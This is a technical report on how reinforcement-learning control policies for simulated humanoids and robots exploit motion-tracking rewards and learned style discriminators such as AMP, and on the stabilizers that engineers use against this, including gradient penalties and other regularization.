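# How control policies exploit learned style discriminators and motion-tracking rewards

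## Background: teaching simulated bodies to move by imitating recorded motion

Motion imitation trains simulated characters and humanoid robots to move like people or animals. Engineers record a person walking, kicking or dancing. A neural network then controls a simulated body, and a program rewards it when the body's movements resemble the recording. Over a great many attempts, the network learns to produce movements that earn a high reward. Animators use the method for characters in films and games, and robotics laboratories use it to develop controllers for real robots.

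The reward is a number computed from the body's movement, and it can be high even when the movement is poor. A body may receive most of the available reward while dragging a foot or holding one arm still. The reason depends on how the body works, how the network learns and how the program measures resemblance to the recorded motion.

### The body and its controllers

A simulated humanoid consists of rigid pieces, called links, connected by joints. A physics simulator uses masses, forces and contacts to compute where each link will be a fraction of a second later. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) trained a humanoid to walk, kick and somersault. It has 13 links, stands 1.62 m tall and weighs 45 kg. Its knees and elbows bend like hinges, and its other joints turn about three axes. Robots tend to have simpler joints. The 1.8 m sprinting robot in *Push the Limit* (Huang, Li and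 colleagues, 2026) has 17 driven joints: ten in the legs, one in the waist and six in the arms.

The root, usually the pelvis, is the base link from which engineers measure the positions of the others. No motor drives it. *DeepMimic* and later work treat it as free to move and turn in space, and *Direct Dynamic Retargeting for Humanoid Imitation Learning from Videos* (2026) describes a humanoid as a floating base plus actuated joints. To move its pelvis forward or upward, the body has to push against the ground. Once it is in the air, moving its joints cannot change the path of its center of mass. A recording gives the position of the pelvis at each instant, but a different body may be unable to move its own pelvis there.

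The policy is the network that controls the body. It receives the body's state (the positions, rotations and speeds of the links) and often a goal, such as a target speed. It usually outputs a target angle for each joint, updated 30 times a second in *DeepMimic* and 50 times a second on many current robots. A proportional-derivative (PD) controller at each joint then acts like a spring with a damper, pulling harder the further the joint is from its target and resisting fast movement.

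The joint controllers produce force from the gap between target and actual angle, so using the recorded angles as targets does not normally reproduce the recorded motion. The joints sag under load, the timing slips and the body falls over. The policy has to learn by trial and error which targets will produce the motion.

### Learning from summed reward

That practice is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. In each episode, the simulator puts the body into a starting pose and the policy controls it for some seconds, with a little randomness added to its commands. A formula computes a reward after every step. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to make commands more likely if they led to a higher total reward than expected. Most of the systems described here use an algorithm called proximal policy optimization, which limits how much a single update can change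 the policy.

The algorithm tries to increase the sum of rewards over an episode, usually counting later rewards slightly less. A poor pose now can therefore increase this sum if it leads to better poses later, while ending an episode early loses any reward still to come. The algorithm also learns only from movements the body has already tried, so a much better motion has no influence on training if the random variation never comes near it.

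Simulation lets a policy make an enormous number of attempts. Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, ran 5,280 simulated copies of a robot dog in parallel and gathered about 4.2 years of experience in 16 hours on one graphics processor. With that much practice, a policy can find odd ways of earning reward that no engineer thought to rule out.

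### Why engineers use recorded motion

Escontrela and colleagues report that a legged robot rewarded only for forward speed will often flail its limbs or strike the ground hard, partly because the simulator models such contacts inaccurately in ways that raise the reward. When they rewarded a simulated robot dog only for following speed and turning commands, it moved by vibrating its legs. They considered this motion too violent to try on the real robot.

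Humanoids show the same tendency. Merel, Tassa and colleagues (2017), in *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation*, found that simple rewards tend to produce stereotyped movement that does not look human. Huang and colleagues say the fastest bipedal robots before theirs ran with flailing arms and rigidly upright torsos. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *HuMBLE*, note that controllers optimized to follow commands and resist pushes tend toward a mechanical gait.

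Engineers can respond by adding penalties by hand. One widely used reward for legged robots, which Escontrela and colleagues took as a comparison, needs 13 extra terms, including penalties for large torques, abrupt changes of command and collisions. Somebody must tune the weight of each term, and often has to start again for a new robot or task. In *AMP*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) make the more basic objection that nobody has a general formula for naturalness. Rules of thumb such as symmetry, stability and low effort improve realism, but they do not suit every behavior. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) makes the same case for ordinary walking, where torso, limbs and ground contacts must be coordinated in ways that are hard to specify fully.

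A recording provides an example of natural movement, so designers don't have to define it. It also narrows the search during training. Li, Hutter and Krause (2025) argue in *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* that for complicated bodies, this help with exploration matters as much as how the result looks, because unguided trial and error rarely finds useful movement.

The recordings come from motion-capture studios, ordinary video or animators who pose a figure by hand. Engineers then fit them to the body that will imitate them, a step called retargeting. Zhang and colleagues captured about three hours of human walking, running, turning and sidestepping at 120 frames a second. They mapped it onto a skeleton with human-like joints and the robot's proportions, then onto the robot itself. This produces a set of reference clips, each a sequence of poses for the policy to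 imitate. Retargeting of this sort works mainly with geometry and does not check whether the forces are physically consistent, so a clip can contain feet that slide while bearing weight, or poses in which the robot would topple.

### Two ways to score resemblance

*DeepMimic* uses a tracking reward, which compares the body with one reference clip, frame by frame. The policy receives a clock signal that indicates how far the clip has run, and at each step a hand-written formula measures how far the body is from the clip's pose at that moment. The formula covers joint angles, joint speeds, the positions of hands and feet, and the center of mass. This report gives its exact form later, along with the ways a policy can neglect parts of it.

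A tracking reward gives detailed feedback at every step, and an engineer can use it to see which part of the motion is wrong. But computing it requires specifying which frame the body should match. This is simple with one clip, but with hundreds, the system needs a way to choose among them, and building a planner to do that can be a substantial project. The reward also penalizes every departure from the clip, including those a task requires. If the clip shows someone walking straight ahead and the user steers left, the body loses reward for turning.

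A style reward comes from a second neural network, the discriminator, which learns to tell reference motion from the policy's motion, so nobody has to write a formula for how alike they are. The idea comes from *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016), which adapted it from image generation, where one network produces pictures and another learns to tell them from real photographs. Here the policy replaces the network that produces pictures. The discriminator trains on fresh samples of the expert's behavior and the policy's, then the policy is updated to make its behavior harder for the current discriminator to distinguish from the expert's. These two steps alternate, ideally until the discriminator can no longer tell the two apart.

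Ho and Ermon gave their discriminator both the expert's states and commands. Motion capture records the body's movement but not the commands sent to its muscles. A year later, Merel and colleagues showed that the method works from partial observations of the body alone, even when the demonstrations come from a body with different physical properties. The resulting motion still looked worse than the best results from tracking.

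The adversarial motion prior, or AMP, largely closed that gap for animated characters in 2021. Its discriminator compares very short stretches of motion with a whole dataset, without a clock or a chosen clip. This produces a style reward for how the body moves, which is added to a separate task reward for what it should achieve. In one example from Peng and colleagues, the task reward for an obstacle course measures only forward progress, the dataset holds clips of running, jumping and rolling, and the policy learns when to use each.

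A tracking reward measures how closely the body matches the clip's pose at the current moment, while a style reward measures how plausibly the last fraction of a second of motion could have come from anywhere in the dataset. The style reward is less strict, so the policy has more freedom to steer, recover from a push or join one skill to another. It also has more freedom to move in ways that nobody wanted. For example, a body that only ever walks may resemble a dataset of walking and dancing quite well at every moment. The discriminator also still requires some design by hand. Li and colleagues point out that engineers choose which measurements it receives, and that the scale of each measurement acts as a hidden weight.

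Both rewards remain in wide use on humanoid robots. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, calls tracking rewards and AMP the basis of humanoid skill learning. Among tracking examples, *mjlab* (2026), a software framework for robot training, includes a *DeepMimic*-style task for the Unitree G1, a humanoid common in research laboratories. *ZEST* (2026) used motion imitation to teach Boston Dynamics' Atlas to crawl and breakdance from motion capture. Zhang and colleagues kept an explicit tracking reward for walking on Atlas and the G1 because it keeps the balance between style and following commands easy to see and adjust. Huang and colleagues instead used AMP-type discriminators to train a robot that ran 100 m at an average of 7.14 m/s, and *DAMP* (2026) relies on a style reward for humanoid walking. The 2025 survey by Li and colleagues finds neither approach better in general and recommends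 choosing based on what the application needs most, such as fidelity to a clip or variety.

### What counts as exploitation

Exploitation means earning imitation reward with motion that does not do what the designers wanted from the imitation. It is a special case of what Bora calls proxy divergence, in which a computable measure indicates success even though the thing it stands for is absent. The term does not imply cunning, because the training algorithm just makes rewarded movements more frequent, and the reward is its only information about what the designers want.

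Whether a departure from the recorded motion counts as an exploit depends on the purpose of the imitation. A robot that shortens its stride to recover from a shove departs from the clip, but it is doing what its builders hoped it would. Stiff arms may ruin a film character, but a warehouse operator who wanted a quiet, efficient gait might not mind them.

When a trained body moves badly, there are three quite different explanations, and they can look identical on video.

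**The bad motion is the reward's true optimum.** A piano practice app that checks only whether each key press falls on the beat will give full marks to a pupil who hits the same key over and over. More practice will make the pupil better at hitting that key, so the fix is to change what the app measures. The vibrating robot dog comes close to this case for a task reward. It held the commanded forward speeds more accurately than the dog trained on real canine motion, and nothing in its reward penalized the vibration.

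Learning can get stuck in a local optimum even when the reward is sound. In the backflip task in *DeepMimic*, a body that cannot yet land earns less reward by jumping than by staying on the ground, so training steers it away from the flip. Similarly, a two-finger typist who switches to ten fingers is slower for the first few weeks, even though the new method is eventually faster. The remedies change how the body trains, including where episodes begin, when they end and how the body explores.

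**The reference is infeasible.** If a body cannot perform the reference motion, neither a different reward nor more training will help, and the reference has to change. Bora used a hand-made clip of a humanoid lifting one leg, in which the center of mass lay 21 cm to the side of the supporting foot. Seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration all failed to produce a stance on one leg. After Bora tilted the supporting leg in the clip, simply playing the clip through the joint controllers kept the other foot off the ground. This evidence comes from one simulated robot and a single training run, but the point is mechanical and does not depend on the sample size.

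In principle, two checks can separate the explanations. An engineer can first test whether the body is able to perform the intended motion. If it is, the engineer can score a good performance with the same reward function and compare that score with the policy's. If the good performance scores higher, training failed to find it, and if it scores lower, the reward function is favoring the wrong behavior.

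These checks are difficult in practice. They require an example of good motion on that particular body, which is often what the project is trying to produce, and a discriminator's scores shift as it continues to train. The explanations can also overlap. If the body can't perform the reference motion, the policy can only approximate it, and the reward determines how. Changing the reward will therefore visibly change the motion even though the reference remains infeasible.

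Huang and colleagues found that when their style reward could fall below zero, the policy learned to end its episodes early to avoid accumulating penalties. Falling over at once was the best available choice if even a good runner would have lost points at every step, but if a good runner would have earned a positive total, the policy had stopped improving too soon. They shifted the reward so that it could never be negative, which removes the advantage of falling in both cases.

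## How a discriminator becomes a reward, and how a policy can fool it

AMP trains its discriminator alongside the policy, so the same movement can earn different rewards early and late in training. The policy's opportunities to exploit the discriminator come from the order of steps in each training round and the formula that converts the discriminator's score into a reward.

### One round of training

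At the start of each round, the current policy moves the simulated body while the program records the movement. In the experiments by Peng and colleagues, one round yields 4,096 time steps, a little over two minutes of movement at 30 steps a second. The program then cuts the recording into transitions, which are pairs of consecutive states a thirtieth of a second apart.

From both states the program extracts a set of measurements, including joint angles, joint speeds and the positions of the hands and feet relative to the pelvis. The discriminator takes these measurements and outputs one number, D, which is high when the transition looks like the reference data. A fixed formula converts D into the style reward, and the program mixes in the task reward:

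total reward = 0.5 × task reward + 0.5 × style reward

Peng and colleagues used these equal weights for all their tasks. When the body only had to copy a single clip, they used the style reward alone.

Next, the program trains the discriminator on several batches. For each batch, it draws 256 transitions at random from the reference clips and 256 from a buffer of the policy's recent motion, then adjusts the network so that its output moves toward +1 for the reference transitions and −1 for the policy's. The buffer holds up to 100,000 samples, or about 24 rounds' worth, which stops the discriminator from fitting only the latest motion. A gradient penalty, which keeps the score from changing steeply around the reference data, also steadies the training.

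Finally, proximal policy optimization updates the policy using the rewards computed at the start of the round. A full training run uses 100 to 300 million time steps, so this cycle repeats roughly 24,000 to 73,000 times.

The discriminator scores new motion before it has trained on that motion, and it affects the policy only through the reward. In image generation, the training algorithm can trace the discriminator's output back through the image to the network that generated it. Here it can't, because a physics simulator stands between the policy and the discriminator. *ADP* (2026), a recent method for humanoid walking, also describes a discriminator that affects the policy only through the reward.

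### From score to reward

The discriminator minimizes a squared error, the least-squares loss:

loss = average of (D − 1)² over reference transitions + average of (D + 1)² over policy transitions

Earlier adversarial imitation methods used a classifier that outputs a probability. Its loss flattens out once the classifier is confident, which can leave the policy with little to learn from. Peng and colleagues therefore used a squared-error loss borrowed from image generation. *On the Effectiveness of Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2017) found that this loss made training more stable there.

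The style reward is then

style reward = max[0, 1 − 0.25 (D − 1)²]

which always lies between 0 and 1.

| Score D | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style reward | 0 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |

A score of 0 is halfway between the two targets, so the discriminator's output favors neither, yet the reward is already three quarters of the maximum. At −1 and below, the reward is exactly zero, so if all of a policy's movements score that low, the reward gives no indication of which was the least bad. The reward decreases again for scores above 1, so the policy gains nothing by pushing the discriminator to an extreme output.

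Current humanoid systems follow this outline but differ in the details. *DAMP* still scores single transitions. *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies the same reward formula to sequences of five steps, and *ADP* uses a squared-error loss on windows of motion. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) returns to a classifier with labels 1 and 0. Style rewards from these systems are therefore not directly comparable.

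### What an ideal discriminator would pay

Suppose the discriminator reached the lowest possible loss. Take one particular transition, and let p_data be how often it occurs in the reference data and p_policy how often it occurs in the policy's motion. Its contribution to the loss is

p_data (D − 1)² + p_policy (D + 1)²

The contribution is smallest where its derivative with respect to D is zero:

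2 p_data (D − 1) + 2 p_policy (D + 1) = 0

Solving for D gives the ideal discriminator:

D* = (p_data − p_policy) / (p_data + p_policy)

Mao and colleagues prove the general version, for any pair of target values. Substituting D* into the reward formula leaves something simple:

ideal style reward = 1 − [p_policy / (p_data + p_policy)]²

If reference motion and policy motion are mixed in equal amounts, the fraction in brackets is the share of this transition's occurrences that come from the policy. If the transition never appears in the data, the share is 1 and the reward is 0. If it appears in the data but the policy rarely produces it, the share is close to 0 and the reward is close to 1. If it is equally common in both, the share is one half and the reward is 0.75.

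Perfect imitation therefore earns a reward of 0.75 at every step, which is also the best average a policy can get from an ideal discriminator. The policy's share, averaged over its own motion, can never be less than one half, because the policy spends most of its time on whatever it overproduces. A transition that the policy performs twice as often as it appears in the data earns only 0.56, even if the body performs it flawlessly.

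But an untrained network that outputs 0 for everything also gives a reward of 0.75, even to a body lying on the floor. A style reward that settles at 0.75 is therefore consistent with both excellent imitation and a discriminator that has learned nothing. A higher average is not a better sign, because it may mean that the discriminator has not kept up with changes in the policy or is making mistakes that the policy exploits. The buffer of older motion can also push the average above 0.75 for a while after the policy changes.

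An engineer also can't directly compare the style rewards of two policies, because each policy trained against its own discriminator. In *Learning to Walk in Costume*, Flores Alvarez, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) therefore scored all their walking policies with one baseline discriminator. This puts the scores on a common scale, but they are only as reliable as that discriminator.

Peng and colleagues cite a theoretical guarantee that their loss minimizes the Pearson χ² divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The proof by Mao and colleagues requires the imitator to aim for a score halfway between the two targets, which would be 0 in AMP. AMP's reward is highest at D = 1, so the proof does not cover it. Perfect imitation is still the best outcome against an ideal discriminator, as calculated above, but real discriminators are not ideal, so policies can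 exploit them.

### Motion unlike the training samples

The formula for D* is undefined for motion that occurs in neither the data nor the policy's past attempts, because both frequencies are zero. The loss doesn't directly constrain the network's output for such motion. The network still outputs a number, which depends on how it generalizes from the motion it was trained on.

If the policy happens to produce a strange movement that scores well, the next update makes that movement more frequent. AMP should usually correct this, because the movement enters the buffer, the discriminator trains on it with a target of −1, and the movement's score falls. This depends on the discriminator continuing to train and on its inputs showing how the movement differs from the reference motion.

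Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, show what can happen without such a correction. They trained networks on a fixed set of camera images with known rewards, then trained policies on the rewards those networks predicted. A simulated two-legged walker received high predicted reward for holding a walking pose without moving. A robot arm meant to lift an object dropped it, but the predicted reward stayed high because the gripper was out of the camera's view. In a stacking task, the arm blocked the camera's view of all the objects. Xu and Denil call these errors reward delusions. Taking the lowest prediction from several networks helped the walker at first, but its performance soon deteriorated because none of the networks predicted reward reliably for its new motion.

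These networks were not discriminators, and Xu and Denil consider adversarial imitation prone to the opposite error, in which the reward is low whatever the body does. Their result applies most directly to a discriminator that is no longer being trained. Peng and colleagues suggest that a trained motion prior could in principle be transferred to new policies and tasks. If engineers freeze the prior when they transfer it, a strange movement that scores well will keep scoring well after a new policy finds it.

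### Irrelevant cues

A discriminator reduces its loss by using any difference between the two sets of samples, even one unrelated to the quality of the motion. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They trained a simulated robot arm to lift a red block, with a discriminator that compared camera images from the robot's attempts with images from 100 human demonstrations. Their standard method, which included a rule for cutting episodes short, reached a reward of about 165 out of a possible 200. When they placed two more blocks on the table that were irrelevant to the task, the reward fell to about 30.

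The discriminator had memorized where the blocks stood at the start of each of the 100 demonstrations. It classified images with any other arrangement as the robot's, however well the arm moved. Żołna and colleagues checked this explanation by starting the robot's training episodes from the block positions in the demonstrations, so that the discriminator could no longer use the positions to tell the two apart. The same method then performed much better. They also tested the original discriminator on 25 new human demonstrations, and it classified them as the robot's.

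The problem grows as the policy improves. Early in training, the policy's movements differ so much from the expert's that the discriminator can separate them by movement alone. As the movements become similar, the remaining differences are increasingly incidental, and the loss trains the discriminator to use them, so a competent policy may lose the reward it learned from.

In another example, *SeMAIL* (2023) trained a simulated cheetah to run using videos of an expert against a different background from the learner's. With an earlier method that kept the background information, the discriminator gave the learner's behavior a near-zero probability of being the expert's, and the learner received almost no useful signal. When *SeMAIL* separated the background from the task-relevant information, the probability rose close to 0.5.

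Żołna and colleagues reduced the problem by using the first ten frames of each episode, before the arm has done anything relevant. If the discriminator can tell the robot's opening frames from the expert's, it must be using an irrelevant cue. Whenever its accuracy on these frames reached chance level, an additional training term discouraged it from telling them apart. With the two extra blocks on the table, the reward rose to about 180. The method also needed random changes to the images, such as brightness and cropping, and without them the reward reached only about 10.

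Xu and Denil attribute the problem to the labels. As a policy improves, some of its attempts become as good as the expert's, but training still labels all of them as fake. They instead treated the policy's attempts as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures, with a preset share of successes. A share of one half worked best in their lifting task. Their discriminator continued to recognize expert demonstrations it had not trained on, while the ordinary one recognized fewer of them as training went on. Xu and Denil's objection also applies to AMP's targets of +1 and −1, since all of the policy's motion gets −1 regardless of quality.

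All these discriminators worked from images, which contain far more irrelevant detail than a list of joint angles and speeds, so the evidence for AMP is indirect. But Żołna and colleagues warn that low-dimensional inputs also need care, and give humanoid control from motion capture as their example. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated character may be physically unable to reproduce a human actor's transitions exactly. In that case, the discriminator always has some difference to use. For instance, if a retargeted clip contains sliding feet, the discriminator could treat the sliding as a mark of genuine reference motion.

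The effect of a cue depends on whether the policy can control it. A policy cannot change the background or a block's starting position, so such cues lower its reward without helping it learn. But if the cue is in how its feet move, the policy may earn reward by reproducing it, which is exploitation in the usual sense.

### Short stretches instead of whole skills

According to Li and colleagues, an AMP-type discriminator usually takes two to eight frames as input. At 30 frames a second, eight frames cover about a quarter of a second. A somersault or a kick takes much longer, so no single score can reflect whether the body completed it. The style reward for a whole episode is just the sum of these local scores.

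A policy can therefore collect reward for fragments of a clip. It can repeat the easy part or hold a pose that the clip passes through. When Peng and colleagues removed the velocity measurements from the discriminator's input, a character trained to imitate a roll along the ground tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground instead of rolling.

The discriminator's short view also makes AMP useful. Peng and colleagues trained a character on some clips of walking and others of punching, none of which showed a person walking up to a target and hitting it. The character learned to walk to the target and then punch it, because each fragment of its motion matched something in the data and the reward didn't require the fragments to come from the same clip. A discriminator that judged several seconds at once would probably have penalized the combination.

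In that experiment, the task reward supplied the missing information about completion by giving a constant 1 per step after the character had hit the target. A policy trained on the style reward alone has no such term, as in the failed front-flip described below.

### Rewards that pay for staying upright or for falling

The sign of a reward can influence behavior even if the discriminator's scores are useless. AMP's style reward is never negative, and in most of the tasks an episode ends when any part of the body other than the feet touches the ground. Each further step upright can therefore add to the total reward, while a fall prevents any more. Suppose an undecided discriminator gives 0.75 per step, and later rewards are discounted by 1% per step, as in the AMP task experiments. A policy that stays upright indefinitely then gets a total of 75 before weighting, compared with almost nothing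 if it falls immediately.

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) analyze this effect, which researchers often call survival bias. They consider the reward −log(1 − D), common in adversarial imitation, where D is the probability that a step came from the expert. This reward cannot be negative either. Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. A looping policy goes from state 1 to state 2, then back to state 1 and to state 2 again before going to the goal.

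An ideal discriminator can be worked out by counting:

- **From state 1 to state 2:** this step makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the looping policy's, so D = 1/2 and the reward is about 0.30 (in base-10 logarithms).
- **From state 2 to the goal:** this step makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the looping policy's, so D = 2/3 and the reward is about 0.48.
- **From state 2 back to state 1:** the expert never does this, so the reward is 0.

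With the same 1% discount, the expert's path earns about 0.77 and the loop about 1.06. The discriminator correctly classifies the backward step as foreign, but the loop still earns more because it collects the reward for the first step twice. AMP's formula produces the same ranking, with about 1.63 for the expert's path and 2.35 for the loop. Longer training would not remove the loop, because it scores higher than the expert's path.

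Kostrikov and colleagues also tested how much of a policy's success could come from the reward's sign alone. They trained a simulated one-legged hopper with a discriminator fixed at 0.5 for every input, so that it contained no information about the expert. The hopper reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than a policy trained to copy the expert's commands directly. When staying up is most of the challenge, decent performance is weak evidence that the policy has learned anything from the discriminator.

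An always-negative reward, such as log D, instead favors ending the episode early. A reward that can take either sign, like the one Huang and colleagues first used to train their sprinting robot, may have the same problem early in training, when the discriminator easily recognizes the policy's clumsy motion and gives it mostly negative scores. Kostrikov and colleagues report that in this situation, policies commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

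The sign of the total reward per step is what matters. Flores Alvarez and colleagues define their style reward as log D, which is negative whenever the discriminator's output D is below 1. (Their table of reward terms gives it the opposite sign, but the values they report are negative.) Their humanoid still learned to balance and walk. Its other reward terms, including those for following commands and protecting its shell, are mostly positive and may well have outweighed the negative style reward.

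Kostrikov and colleagues propose a more general remedy than shifting the reward up or down. Most methods implicitly assign a reward of zero to everything after an episode ends. Their method adds an explicit end state, marked by an extra input, which the discriminator scores like any other state. Ending an episode then earns a high reward if the expert also ends episodes that way. They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block in as few frames as possible. Given 600 human demonstrations, the policy trained with the scored end state learned quickly, while the one trained with the ordinary positive reward failed completely.

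### The front-flip that became a shuffle

Peng and colleagues also trained their humanoid to copy single clips using only the style reward. One clip was a 1.65-second front-flip. The character learned to avoid falling by shuffling forward instead of flipping.

The error is the average distance between the character's joints and those in the clip, measured relative to the pelvis after aligning the timing of the two motions. For the front-flip it was 0.425 m, the largest for any of the humanoid's clips, compared with 0.030 m for walking and 0.067 m for a cartwheel. A policy with a tracking reward had a lower front-flip error of 0.278 m, but this was still that method's worst result on the humanoid. The figures are averages over three training runs for each method.

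Peng and colleagues describe the shuffle as a local optimum, and the evidence mostly supports them. The main cause is unlikely to be a reference motion that the humanoid physically can't perform, because the same humanoid learned a back-flip with either reward. Its error was 0.150 m with AMP and 0.076 m with tracking. The large tracking error on the front-flip leaves some doubt about that clip.

The shuffle is also unlikely to score best. The discriminator trains on the flip's transitions with a target of +1 and on the shuffle's with a target of −1, so a body that suddenly performed the flip well should earn more per step than one that shuffles.

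The obstacle is that half-learned attempts earn too little reward, as with the backflip in *DeepMimic*. For single clips, Peng and colleagues discounted later rewards by 5% per step. At that rate, an attempt that ends in a fall after half a second must earn nearly twice as much per step as the shuffle to match the total reward from continuing to shuffle. Early attempts are unlikely to look convincing enough to earn that much. Survival bias makes the shuffle even harder to abandon here, although it does not make it the best available behavior.

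Tracking methods can discourage the shuffle by ending an episode when the pose strays too far from the reference. AMP cannot apply this rule directly, because it does not specify which frame of the clip the body should match.

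## Discriminator overfitting, gradient penalties and other stabilizers

A half-learned front-flip earned less reward than the shuffle. The reward for a half-learned motion depends on how the discriminator's score changes as the motion improves. If the score is equally low for everything outside the reference data, partial improvement doesn't increase the reward. If the score changes steeply around the data, the policy gets close and then overshoots.

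### Flat floors and steep slopes

Suppose the discriminator receives only one measurement, the length of a walker's stride. The reference strides measure 60 to 70 cm, and the policy currently takes strides of about 30 cm. A useful discriminator's score rises gradually as strides lengthen from 30 cm to 60 cm. Random variation in the policy's commands produces some strides of 28 cm and some of 32 cm. The longer ones earn slightly more reward, so training makes them more common.

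An overfitted discriminator has memorized its examples, so it gives high scores only to strides that nearly match a reference stride and the same low score to all others. AMP's style reward is zero for scores of −1 or less. If the low score is in that range, strides of 30 cm and 55 cm both get zero style reward, which gives the policy no incentive to move toward the longer one. A new recording of the same person would also score badly if its strides didn't closely match the reference strides.

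AMP's networks are large enough to memorize a short clip. The discriminator has more than 500,000 weights between its two hidden layers alone. The walking clip that Peng and colleagues used for single-clip imitation lasts 1.3 seconds, or about 39 transitions at 30 a second, so a batch of 256 reference samples covers each transition six or seven times on average. Even the largest dataset in their experiments, 434 seconds of locomotion, holds only about 13,000 transitions.

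A flat floor can also appear without memorization. Early in training, the policy's motion is so unlike the reference motion that any reasonable discriminator can separate the two. Li and colleagues call this saturation and consider it worst where useful exploration is already rare, as in walking over rough terrain. An engineer can distinguish the two cases by scoring reference clips held out of the discriminator's training. If the scores are high, the discriminator has learned a real difference between the policy's motion and the data. If they are low, it has memorized its training clips. Żołna and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 25 new human demonstrations.

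In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a discriminator can reach perfect separation. They trained an AMP walking policy on 74 clips, stopped updating it after 0.5, 2 or 5 million samples, and retrained the discriminator against the fixed policy's motion. In every case the discriminator classified all samples correctly within 75 training iterations, and its output for the policy's motion fell to almost zero. The test used an ordinary classifier loss and a fixed policy, whereas in normal training the discriminator gets only a few batches before the policy changes. Diwan and colleagues suggest that these changing inputs may be why adversarial imitation works as well as it does, but leave the question open.

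Steep slopes can make the policy's stride length oscillate later, once it has reached 60 cm. The discriminator has learned to give short strides low scores, so its curve may still be rising as it passes through the reference data. A stride of 75 cm then scores higher than one of 65 cm, and the policy lengthens its stride too far. The discriminator next trains on these long strides with a target of −1, which reverses the slope, and the policy shortens its stride again, perhaps to below 60 cm. AMP's reward stops increasing at a score of 1, but this doesn't prevent the oscillation. When the policy's motion overlaps with the data, scores there are well below 1, so the reward can still increase.

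### The gradient penalty

AMP discourages steep slopes by adding a gradient penalty to the discriminator's loss:

penalty = (w/2) × E_data[‖∇D‖²], with w = 10

Here the gradient ∇D measures how fast the score changes as the discriminator's inputs change, and E_data is an average over reference transitions. If the discriminator takes a single measurement as input, the penalty is five times the square of the slope. The penalty is smallest when the slope is zero at the reference data, so the policy gains nothing by going slightly past the reference data.

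A small calculation shows how this also softens the discriminator's judgments. Place one reference transition and one policy transition a distance d apart, and suppose the score rises in a straight line from −a at the policy's transition to +a at the reference. The slope is 2a/d, and the whole loss is

2(1 − a)² + 20a²/d²

which is smallest when

a = d²/(d² + 10)

Without the penalty, a would be 1 at any distance, and the style reward would rise from 0 at the policy's transition to 1 at the reference. With the penalty, a is 0.91 at a distance of 10 units, so the discriminator still separates the two transitions almost as strongly. At a distance of 1 unit, a is only 0.09, and the reward rises from 0.70 to 0.79. Policy transitions close to the reference therefore keep most of their reward.

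These distances are in the units of the discriminator's inputs, so rescaling the inputs changes the effect of a given w. A value that works in one system may not suit another.

The penalty applies only at the reference data. Because real discriminators are nonlinear, the score can be flat at a reference sample and drop sharply right beside it. Even a spike that memorizes the sample has zero penalty if its peak is exactly on the sample. Networks tend to learn smoother functions than this, so flattening the score at many neighboring samples probably flattens the area around them too, but the penalty does not require it.

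The gradient penalty also does not limit scores far from the data. A discriminator could give a high score to a body spinning on its back without increasing the penalty. Only the rest of the discriminator's loss can lower that score, and only after the policy has tried the motion.

Diwan and colleagues tested how a discriminator scores motion near the reference data. They perturbed reference transitions for walking by increasing amounts and scored the results with a discriminator from standard AMP training, for which they list a penalty weight of 5. The average score fell with distance from the data, as it should, but scores at any one distance varied widely relative to their average. Some variation is reasonable, because a small perturbation to a wrist matters less than one to a supporting knee. Still, the average trend may be hard to detect from the few variations a policy tries.

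### What happens without it

When Peng and colleagues trained policies on single clips without the gradient penalty, performance fluctuated widely during training, the final motions had visible artifacts, and many skills took much longer to learn. They rank the penalty as the most important component they tested, ahead of velocity inputs to the discriminator.

Pose error, the performance measure, doesn't depend on the discriminator, so the fluctuations were in the motion itself. The artifacts may have been exploits that the discriminator scored highly, or training may have stopped partway through an oscillation. Comparing the discriminator's scores for the artifacts and the reference motion would help distinguish these explanations, but the published comparison includes only pose errors and videos.

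The experiment also compared the system with and without the penalty, leaving everything else unchanged. It shows that the discriminator needed some restraint under those settings, though other forms might have worked as well.

### A comparison of 500,000 agents

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) provides the broadest evidence on alternatives. The researchers trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated tasks. The tasks included running with several bodies, one of them a humanoid, and using a robot hand to open a door or hammer a nail. Each task had 11 demonstrations. The researchers chose settings at random from more than 50 design options and scored every agent by the task's own reward, which the discriminator never received. For each option they reported the 95th percentile of performance, roughly the best result an engineer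 could expect from 13 random configurations.

Spectral normalization worked best overall. It rescales each layer's weights so that the layer can't amplify a change in its input by more than a fixed factor, which limits the discriminator's slope everywhere, including in regions with no data.

The gradient penalty performed slightly worse, on par with weight decay and dropout, two standard techniques for preventing overfitting. Weight decay continually pulls the network's weights toward zero, which makes sharp spikes in its output harder to produce. The best setting was much stronger than is usual in supervised learning. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training so that it cannot rely on a few details. The best version removed half of the inputs and three quarters of the hidden units at a time.

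On the four easiest running tasks, agents did very well without explicit discriminator regularization. Regularization mattered more for the humanoid and the hand. Orsini and colleagues also found that an unregularized discriminator did best when it learned very slowly, with a step size 100 to 300 times smaller than the policy's. With the gradient penalty, spectral normalization, dropout or weight decay, the step size mattered much less. This helps reconcile their results with AMP's, because Peng and colleagues used a larger step size for the discriminator than for the policy, which probably made removing the penalty more damaging.

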